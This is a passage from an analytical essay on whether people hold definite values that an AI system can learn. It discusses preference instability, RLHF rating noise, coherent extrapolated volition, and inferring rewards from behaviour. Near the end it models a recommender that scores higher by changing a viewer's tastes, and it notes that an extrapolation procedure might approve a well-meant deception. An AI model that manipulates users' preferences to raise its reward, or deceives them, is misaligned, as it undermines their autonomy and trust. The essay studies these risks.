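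These are good objections to the claim that aspiration needs a new theory of rationality, but they don't show that the earlier person already held the later value. In Katsafanas's own example, a man comes to love features of running that he hadn't noticed when he started, so a machine that questioned him on his first run would not have learned about them. Katsafanas's remark about role models helps the channel model more. A machine could learn from people who love music what loving music involves and offer the student a better class, but it wouldn't learn from them whether she will come to love music or whether she should.

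In practice developers do much less than this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that common training methods fix the signal when the data are collected, so the finished system works from a snapshot while its users keep changing. LaCroix's answer was to keep communicating. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers that defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. Continued communication deals with values that have already changed. It also helps with future values, provided the decision can wait or be reversed later.

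Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a useful line here. When people change their minds because they have learned something, a machine can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. But some changes come from drift, from a deliberate decision to live differently, or from adapting to an oppressive situation, and then the later preferences needn't be any better informed than the earlier ones. More information doesn't tell the machine which to serve. (It is worse still if the machine's own conduct brings about the change.)

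### Behaviour that fits any values

Even if a person has settled values, with no circular or missing preferences, a machine may be unable to work out what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a strong version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person with two components. The reward function R scores each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a complete account of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's competence and all of their biases. A pair fits the person's behaviour if

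p(R) = π

The machine has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this easier by assuming that it knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that haven't arisen.

If a man sets his alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning, most people would say that he wants to get up early but lacks the willpower. The same behaviour also fits some much stranger combinations of what he wants and how he acts on it.

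| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and would behave like this whatever he wanted |
| Greedy: always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always makes the worst choice |

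Every reward function is compatible with the man's behaviour, because the indifferent planner in the table would produce that behaviour from any of them. The machine therefore can't rule out any set of values from his behaviour until it assumes something about how he plans. Without such an assumption, it can't limit the damage by being careful either. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the man's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

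Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits gives the policy in one short further step, by applying the planner to the reward. So for some small constant c,

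K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

In the other direction, a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the strange pairs in the table, so with another small constant d,

K(strange pair) ≤ K(π) + d ≤ K(p, R) + c + d

No pair that fits can be much simpler than the strange ones. The proof of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the strange ones, which is probably right, because it has to specify the man's biases in detail. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce this pattern.

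The most alarming rival reverses both parts of the sensible pair. It flips the sign of the reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever the reward favours. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. But a machine that adopted the reversed reward would try to give the man the opposite of what he wants.

Asking him doesn't avoid the result, because what he says is also behaviour. If he tells the machine that he would like to get up earlier, an anti-greedy planner accounts for that as easily as for the alarm. In Shannon's terms, this is distortion that a receiver can't undo. Uncertainty about R remains even though there is no noise and the received signal is complete.

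Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a person who has a reward function that a machine can't identify. The message exists but can't be read, so the theorem can't be used to prove that people have no settled values. However, one part of the paper gives that view some support. To show how much goes into a sensible reading of someone's behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values shift with trivial things such as the order of the questions. If the standard for a sensible reading shifts in the same way, there may be more than one sensible reading to find.

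They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often guess one another's wants and weaknesses, and their guesses often agree, so people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. A machine would need some of the same assumptions. Similarly, a telegraph operator receiving a message has to know Morse code beforehand and can't learn it from the clicks alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the machine assume people make fairly sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, and that their mistakes mostly come from those limits. On that assumption, it would be very odd for the man to put effort into finding the worst thing to do at every moment. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted a related idea, which explains biases as good solutions to the problems of an ancestral environment. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice and objected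 that human goals are not evolution's goals. The newer proposal doesn't need the ancestral environment, but it is still an assumption about what counts as rational, and its proponents acknowledge that part of its appeal is normative. It therefore supports the theorem while offering a way to work within it.

### Which claims the channel model survives

An eighteen-year-old asks an AI adviser to decide whether she should study law or music. The adviser knows every fact about her as she is today and has interpreted them all correctly, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of interpreting her does not arise. If some fact about her settles the question, the channel model still holds, though it may need a longer message or a more flexible format. If no fact settles it, she had no message to send on this question.

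Suppose someone prefers music to law, law to medicine, and medicine to music. If she asks only about law and music, her preference is clear. The circularity would matter only if medicine were also an option. It refutes any model that requires her values to form a ranking, as much of current practice does. But a model that can represent each preference separately fails only on questions where those preferences conflict.

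Or suppose she wants music when with her band and law when with her parents. The adviser can know both facts, but it can choose between music and law only if she has a settled view about which setting should count for more. Many people do, so variation with context by itself only complicates the adviser's task.

If the two degrees are on a par for her, the adviser can know that too, and can know that it should hand the decision back. This is an odd success for a model of communication, because the adviser has received the whole message and still can't do what she asked. But it isn't dangerous, as long as the adviser doesn't mistake parity for a tie and toss a coin.

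The most serious problem for the communication view is that people's values can change as a result of the choices they make. Three years of law might make a student someone who prizes precision and a good argument, while three years of music might make her someone who would find that life unbearable. Even with a perfect forecast of both outcomes, her adviser would learn only that she would be glad of her choice either way. If she doesn't already care more about becoming one of these people than the other, nothing about her today determines which forecast to act on. For a decision like that, the assumption that a definite message exists before transmission is false, and a better channel or format won't make it true.

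The student may still be sure that she doesn't want to be lied to or to leave with debts she can't repay. The adviser can learn these preferences from her, and they might even rule out one of the degrees. The objection therefore defeats the channel model only on questions where a person has no settled preference to communicate, as with her choice of degree. How much it limits the model overall depends on how many questions are of that kind.

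## Whether unstable answers are noise or a missing message

People often give different answers to the same question on different days. A rater who does this may have a definite view and have made a mistake on one of the days, in which case asking her a few more times will reveal it. But she may have no view and have given whichever answer came to mind. The majority of five answers would still always favour one of two options, but she wouldn't hold that view. She may also have changed her mind between the two days, in which case combining her answers mixes an old view with a new one.

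The channel model can handle slips and, with some effort, changes of mind, but not cases where there is no view to communicate. How widely the objection applies therefore depends partly on what causes unstable answers.

### What noise would look like

Suppose a rater prefers option A, but picks B by mistake with probability e each time someone asks her. In the simplest version of this model her slips are independent of one another. They are no more likely after a fortnight than after an hour, and rewording the question makes no difference if its meaning stays the same. The chance that any two of her answers agree is

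(1 − e)² + e²

With e at 20%, that comes to 68%, however far apart the two answers are.

Averaging works well in this case. The majority of five answers is wrong only if she slips at least three times, and the chance of that is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

Five questions therefore cut the error rate from 20% to about 6%.

If someone with no view is asked the same question five times and mentally tosses a coin each time, at least four of her answers will agree 37.5% of the time, so she will often seem to have a clear preference. Asking her twenty times would usually show that she has none, since a coin-tosser gives the same answer sixteen or more times only about 1% of the time. But few people could answer a question twenty times without remembering their earlier answers.

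### Answers that depend on how people are asked

Psychologists have shown that simple noise can't explain some inconsistent preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. For each pair, the students chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

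If choices and prices express the same preference, people should ask more for the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they chose the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because students who reversed had rated their original preferences just as strong as the other students had.

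Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether slips could explain the mismatch between students' choices and prices. They assumed that each student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes misreports that preference when choosing or when pricing. Under those assumptions, the frequencies of the four possible combinations of choice and price determine p(1 − p). The calculated value was between 0.27 and 0.32 in their three experiments, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25 for any probability p, so no rate of slips fits the data.

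Their explanation was that people do the two tasks differently. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and doesn't lower it enough to account for the odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the chance of losing money.

In one of the experiments, 14 students played for real money and answered everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still made reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Averaging would favor the safe bet if applied to his choices but the long shot if applied to his prices, and further repeats would only have made each conclusion look more secure. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found similar reversals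 among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Wording alone can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described a disease expected to kill 600 people and two programmes for fighting it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Roughly three-quarters of respondents chose the certain rescue. A second group read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme. Roughly three-quarters of them chose the gamble.

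Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show that any one person would contradict herself. But random errors wouldn't produce opposite majorities, and a larger sample wouldn't have made the groups agree. In Shannon's terms, the effect is closer to distortion than to noise, because a given wording tends to shift answers in the same direction. A receiver couldn't easily correct for it, though, since it is hard to say which of the two descriptions is undistorted.

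Someone who answers a question about bets or epidemics is at least weighing something. But people also answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. He reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers had little correlation with their own earlier answers. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on feedback for training language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues describe these answers, given months apart, as essentially random.

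A low correlation doesn't prove that people had no opinions, since a vague question would lower it even among people who had them. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite a finding that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when surveys offer "I don't know" as an option. This is harder to explain away, because many respondents will evidently say they have no message to send if given the option.

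Constructed preferences, which people form when asked a question, differ from non-attitudes because they reflect something the person cares about. The student probably constructed his price of 650 points, but it reflected his desire to win a lot of points.

### Who should get the kidney

Bets differ from the judgments that matter most in alignment. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied moral choices by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. Individuals gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three that divided people.

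In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with many more people. Of 1,410 recruits, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years of life gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

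On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the features were more evenly balanced.

Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their own more common answer about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten repeats, well above those averages. But an average of 20% could come from everyone departing from their usual answer a fifth of the time, or from slightly more than half the people tossing coins while the rest always give the same answer. The smaller study suggests that people do differ a great deal, since individual stability on its divisive pairs ranged from 50% to 100%.

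Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people's answers drifted over time. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions would pick the same patient, after correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was only −0.12, but we would expect no correlation if the changes were simple noise.

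Some of the disagreement between sessions arises because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a person's rule. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, models fitted to different sessions agreed only 89% of the time. For real participants the figure was 80%, not far above the 73% agreement between models of different people. But the shortage of answers should affect sessions a day apart as much as sessions a week apart, so it doesn't explain the decline over time.

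The decline also hides several patterns. Keswani and colleagues grouped the 404 people by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were stable and whether the models fitted to them were stable.

| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also narrowed their attention, starting from more features |
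| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They went on weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They weighed many features and kept changing the weights |

The 55 people with unstable answers but a stable model come closest to showing noise around a settled view. The people who narrowed their attention are harder to interpret. They might have been working out what they thought about kidneys, as people often do when they make many similar choices, or they might have been getting tired. A developer would want to keep the change in the first case and discard it in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

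People with unstable answers were also harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a small language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Noise alone would produce a gap like this, since no model can predict random slips.

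The effect of time on the error rate is more informative. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors on the 153 unstable participants increased with time since the training session in three cases out of four. For these people, a record of moral preferences began to go out of date within days. But they were laypeople deciding hypothetical cases, and a doctor who makes such decisions for a living might be more consistent.

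### Unstable answers as weak preferences

The simple noise model also wrongly assumes that a person is equally likely to slip on every question. People changed their answers more often on hard cases. The standard explanation in economics and psychology is a random-utility model, such as the noisily rational chooser described earlier. In such a model, a random disturbance changes the options' scores at every decision, and a small disturbance can reverse a close call but not an easy one.

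The formula for such a chooser implies that someone who picks A over B 80% of the time values A more by ln 4, or about 1.4 units, while someone who picks A 99% of the time values it more by about 4.6. The occasional B answers therefore show how weak the preference for A is, and are not mistakes. The message is the 80% rate, so a decoder that records only "prefers A" loses part of it.

Boerstler and colleagues found the pattern this model predicts. They used each person's answers to estimate how much priority that person gave to each patient. On the divisive pairs, people answered more consistently when the two priorities were further apart, with a correlation of about 0.5. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 seconds for usual ones, whereas carelessness would have made the unusual answers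 faster.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, applied the same idea to Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. They had 101 people choose between a bet and each of nine sure sums from £4 to £12, with four repeats of each choice. From these choices they estimated the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time. The safe bet offered a 70% chance of £15 and the long shot a 30% chance of £40. People picked the safe bet in 83% of direct choices between the two, and its median estimated value was also higher, at a little over £9 against £7 for the long shot. The reversals largely disappeared when values were estimated this way, but came back strongly when people named their prices directly.

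Loomes and Pogrebna also show that a lopsided pattern of inconsistencies does not rule out noise. In their constructed example, 100 people with orderly but noisy preferences choose between the safe bet, the long shot and a sum of money. On average, about 13 would make circular choices in one direction and 3 in the other.

The random-utility defence therefore succeeds as long as the question stays in one form. People's choices between bets contain a definite but noisy message, and averaging helps to recover it. The prices they give contain a conflicting message that is about as regular. People do have a message to send about these bets, but it depends on the form of the question, and nothing in the answers shows which form to trust. Developers who collect both comparisons and numerical scores from the same raters could run into the same problem.

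The defence is also incomplete at the midpoint. Someone who picks each of two options half the time may have compared them carefully and found them equally good, or she may never have thought about either. A random-utility model can't distinguish these cases from her choices alone.

### Ratings used to train language models

Ghafouri and colleagues bring these distinctions to the ratings that developers collect. They sort ratings into four kinds.

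| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Wildly different scores for the same item, with nothing in it to have a preference about |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the time | Different scores when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the process, such as misreading the task | Effects of presentation order, or high scores for obvious failures |
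| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may be weakly formed | Steady scores across time and wording that fit the person's related judgments |

Researchers can test whether a rater's answers are stable by repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, or comparing her scores on related items. None of these tests would detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", because her ratings would consistently measure how comforting a response is.

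In the PRISM chats, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or factual questions, and none came from the 18 cases involving opinions, contested values or tasks such as writing a story.

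Taken at face value, this poses little problem for the channel model, since little depends on whether a greeting deserves 10 or 100. But the coders identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they were always more likely to classify greetings that way than politics. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are.

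Judgments of harm are closer to the cases that worry people. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0. A single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, and at least one pair is debatable because it matches a question about the degrees of a bank's senior executives with one about where its chief executive studied.

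The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures overstate the effect. The 13.2 points are the difference in average ratings between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much.

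The 18.6% seems to combine two results. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 requests scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests (about 11%), and panels from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Adding the two counts gives 28 out of 150, or nearly 19%.

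A larger problem is that "inconsistent" here describes ratings of different requests, since nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice. The measure compares the spread of a person's ratings on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread of random selections from all of her ratings. Someone who gives 5 to a question about cookie settings and 95 to a request to track down an ex-partner has a wide spread for a good reason. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at many levels of harm, so attentive raters should have given a wide range of scores.

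The changed verdicts show that the outcome depends on which raters a developer keeps. The more consistent half gave higher harm ratings on average, so a developer who kept only those raters would probably get a stricter model. But the other raters may still have had views, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the model.

### What data would separate the explanations

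To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions twice in one day and again some weeks later, using at least two wordings and allowing "no view" as an answer. They could then show people their conflicting answers and ask about them. For a question with two options, the explanations predict roughly the following.

| Explanation | Two answers on the same day | Answers weeks apart | Answers to different wordings | When shown the conflict |
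|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around a firm view | Usually agree | Agree just as often | Agree just as often | She calls one answer a slip |
| Weak preference | Agree somewhat more than half the time | Agree just as often | Agree just as often | She says it was a close call |
| Considered revision | Usually agree | Agree less often, until she settles on a new view | Usually agree | She gives a reason and stands by the later answer |
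| Constructed preference | Usually agree | Usually agree if the setting is the same | Differ in a predictable direction | She may defend both |
| No view | Agree about half the time | Agree about half the time | Agree about half the time | She has no reason to favour either |

Real people will fit these rows less neatly. Remembering their earlier answers makes people more consistent within a day than they would otherwise be. Someone with no view may have a habit, such as always picking the option on the left, that looks like a preference until the order changes. People can also be slow to change their minds after reflection, especially while their values are still forming, so two weeks may be too short to see it.

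Asking people about their conflicting answers can also change what they think. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had made reversals for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only after the interviewer explained that a series of trades, each matching their stated preferences, would leave them with fewer and fewer points. Two refused to change anything and insisted their original answers expressed their true feelings. The six might have been correcting a mistake, but they might also have constructed a new preference to satisfy the interviewer.

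Existing studies use parts of this design. Keswani and colleagues repeated pairs both within and between sessions, but their measure of response stability pools all the repeats, so it can't separate slips from changes of mind. They conclude that researchers can't learn from choices alone why people change, and need to collect people's reasons too.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that one part of the design, repeating 5% of the items, would add only $250 to a $5,000 rating project. This would identify raters whose answers are unstable, but it would not show whether those raters had constructed their preferences or had none. To find that out, a developer would also have to write reworded versions of the questions and check that they mean the same thing as the originals.

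## Whether the message can be redefined so that one exists

A rater whose answers keep changing may still have a definite message to send, though not the preference the developer asked about. Her answers might follow a rule that depends on the setting, or they might reflect something more stable. She might also settle on one answer if she had longer to think. A defender of the channel model can replace U with any of these and claim that the message exists.

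### A verdict for every context

The smallest change is to make the message a function, f(context) = verdict, which Cao's model already allows. This handles values that vary with context, because each context has its own entry.

But the list gets long. The patients in the kidney study had eight features. If each feature had only two possible values, there would be 256 kinds of patient and 32,640 pairs to choose between, and participants judged only 60 pairs in a session. A ninth feature would raise the number of pairs to 130,816.

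Any pair that nobody asks about stays blank, and the answers a person has given are consistent with every way of filling the blanks. A developer can fill them by assuming that each feature has a fixed weight, so that eight numbers settle every case. That may be a good guess, but the formula also produces a verdict where the person has none, and in those cases the message comes from the developer's assumption.

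### Whatever produces the verdicts

Those eight weights are a small generator that produces a long list of verdicts and covers new cases. Wentworth hopes to rebuild human values from a small inborn generator and the right data, which is appealing for the same reason, on a larger scale.

The online essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* tries to put numbers on the advantage. It argues that human values are learnable only because evolution squeezed motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain. It even counts inconsistency as a good sign, because compressing many considerations into a few signals loses detail. The numbers come from a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from demonstrations:

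m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k the number of features that the reward depends on, ε the tolerated shortfall and δ the chance of failure. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the learner has to look. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps), a reward with 1,000 features calls for about 21 billion demonstrations, and one with ten features about 120 million.

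The essay treats 20 billion as a minimum, but the formula gives a sufficient number, and fewer might be enough. The formula therefore can't show that complex values are unlearnable. It also assumes that the learner already knows which features matter. One commenter makes a related point about language models, which may represent how good something is along a single internal direction. A model might also have a single direction for elephants, but nobody could explain to an alien what elephants are by sending one number.

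The essay suggests testing whether predictions of a person's choices stop improving much after about 150 comparisons, as they should if her values have about ten dimensions. A positive result would be encouraging for anyone trying to learn what she values today, but it wouldn't show that the generator leads to only one set of values.

We can write a person's values as V = G(E), where G is the generator and E is her experience. Values may well be like language. Children are born able to learn a language, but whether a child ends up speaking Finnish or Tamil depends on who talks to her. Wentworth himself expects a machine to recover a person's values only up to the ordinary variation among people with similar surroundings, which includes much of what siblings disagree about.

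A perfect copy of G would therefore give the student's adviser forecasts for law and for music, but these wouldn't settle her choice. Adding her past experience to the message specifies her current values, including any gaps. The generator is short because it leaves out the part of E that hasn't happened yet, which is the part she is asking about.

### What people would want on reflection

Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense he wants box B. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this Fred's volition in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had spent more time together, and then act where those wishes agree.

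He knew that this might not answer every question, and suggested three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how far those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

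This makes the proposal harder to refute than it first appears. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, limits the AI to what most extrapolated people would predictably want. Nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, for instance, while disagreeing about much else. In a remark quoted in the reference entry *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky says that where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose for people. So if the student's wiser selves split between law and music, the AI would leave both open to her, but it could do so only until the application deadline.

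Reflection may not settle in one place, because where it ends can depend on the order in which considerations come up. The flat-hunter with circular preferences ignores a £50 difference in monthly rent but not a £100 one. If she first reflects on how small savings add up, she may decide that £50 does matter more than ten minutes' travel, and rank the flats C, B, A. If she first reflects on how travelling time adds up, she may decide that even £100 isn't worth the longer journey, and rank them A, B, C. Either way, she knows more than she did and her preferences are no longer circular.

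A defender would say she should consider both facts together. Flat C saves her £1,200 a year over flat A but adds about 150 hours of travel, so she would save £8 for each extra hour. If she has a settled view of what an hour is worth to her, she will find it on reflection, and the order in which she considers the facts won't matter. If she has none, thinking about the money first may lead her to one view and thinking about the hours first to another, and she may be content with either.

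For whole populations, there is also a choice between extrapolating people's values first and finding what they have in common first. The online essay *CEV* observes that a Marxist, a libertarian and a religious fundamentalist may treat their neighbours in much the same way, though each one's ideal world would be hell for the others. It concludes that agreement gets harder the further the AI extrapolates, and suggests starting with what people have in common. One commenter replies that people might learn to compromise as they reflect, which would favour extrapolating first. Both could be right about different groups, in which case somebody would have to choose which order to use.

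Yudkowsky would let the procedure revise itself. The programmers build a version good enough to determine what procedure people would want, and that procedure replaces it. But he grants that different acceptable starting points may lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, provided people end up somewhere good to live.

That's a reasonable attitude for someone who wants a good future. But it's a large concession for the channel model, because if two procedures start with the same people and end with different values, part of the message came from the programmers. There is also no record of the true values to check the result against. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and send back a single bit, yes or no. He also sees the difficulty with this, since Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000.

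The procedure isn't neutral either. *Position* points out that the procedure takes accuracy and competence for granted, since people can't reflect well without them, but doesn't protect honesty in the same way. If the AI concluded that idealised people would approve of a well-meant deception, it would carry it out. *Position* would rule out such deception whatever people would want. Two other works doubt that there is an endpoint to find. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the picture of a hidden goal that AI must help humanity discover.

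### Adding up partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, has proposed a more modest target than what a person would want after years of reflection. He wants a single utility function that captures her current preferences, including their contradictions.

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which compare situations in one respect and ignore the rest, as in "I'd rather be rich than poor". They exist in a person's mental models, so a machine would look there and not only at her behaviour. Asking her brief hypothetical questions brings out more of them. The machine then extends each one to cover other situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up, weighted by how strongly she holds them. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, change the weights.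 In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he works through the procedure for a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences.

Adding partial preferences together is difficult. *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* describes how an earlier version could score two options equally even though the only direct comparison between them favoured one. For example, a woman might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cola and coffee to lemonade, all equally strongly. If each preference adds a point to the preferred drink and takes one from the other, tea scores 1. Coffee loses a point to tea but gains two against cola and lemonade, so it also scores 1.

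Asking her to compare tea with cola and lemonade would fix this. If she prefers tea both times, tea goes up to 3 and coffee stays at 1. But the result would then depend on which questions the machine asks, and a question can create the preference it was meant to measure. Armstrong uses short hypotheticals partly for this reason.

He acknowledges that the machine constructs the utility function rather than discovering it, and that the designer has many choices to make. He hopes that these choices won't matter much and that every reasonable version will avoid disasters. That may well be true, since a strong preference against killing everyone should survive most ways of adding up preferences. On questions where preferences are more evenly balanced, though, the result depends on how they are added up, so part of the message comes from the procedure itself.

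### When the receiver can change the source

People change, so another remedy is to keep asking them what they want, as LaCroix recommended. This works when they change for their own reasons, just as a shop can keep up with its customers' changing tastes. It goes wrong when the system that asks them can also change what they want.

Suppose a video service recommends either a documentary or a rant on each of two days. It tries to maximise how much the viewer enjoys each video as she watches it, on a scale from 0 to 10. She prefers documentaries at first, but watching a single rant permanently changes her taste.

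| Her taste | Documentary | Rant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 |
| Changed | 1 | 10 |

The service has four possible plans.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, documentary | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Documentary, rant | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Rant, documentary | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rant, rant | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Showing her a rant on both days scores highest, because the service gives up three points on the first day to gain four on the second. Over thirty days, the same strategy would earn 293 points, against 180 for documentaries. The service has perfect information about her taste on both days and scores higher by changing it. In Shannon's terms, a service that gave all its viewers the same taste would reduce the entropy of the source to zero and would then need no channel.

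Treating her taste as part of the context doesn't help. "Documentaries for the original taste, rants for the changed one" is a correct and complete list of verdicts, but the service still scores more by changing her taste.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of such cases. At each step t the world is in a state s and the person in a cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects her judgments, including beliefs and moods. The system takes an action a, which can change both:

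T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The video service is an example, because two documentaries score 12 points and two rants score 6 under the viewer's original taste, but 2 and 20 under her changed taste.

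Their model assumes that the machine has full information about all of these reward functions and how the person moves between them, so a better channel couldn't remove the ambiguity. They also prove, for a class of cases with two tastes where the person can't return to the first, that a system planning far enough ahead scores higher by changing the person's taste if the new taste allows a higher average score than the old one could. Planning only one day ahead would protect the viewer here, since a documentary scores more on day one. But it would encourage clickbait, which gets attention at once and loses people's trust later.

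The figures don't show that the change is bad, either. If we call the documentary a pop song and the rant a symphony, the same table describes a teacher who gives Callard's student a love of classical music. Carroll and colleagues note that their own examples can also make the influence look welcome if a different story is told about the same mathematics. Something the scores leave out must therefore distinguish a teacher from a manipulator.

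### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

If the person's judgment changes, a designer has to say which version of it the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgment counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | It pays to win her approval by any means |
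| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in early views, or change her anyway |
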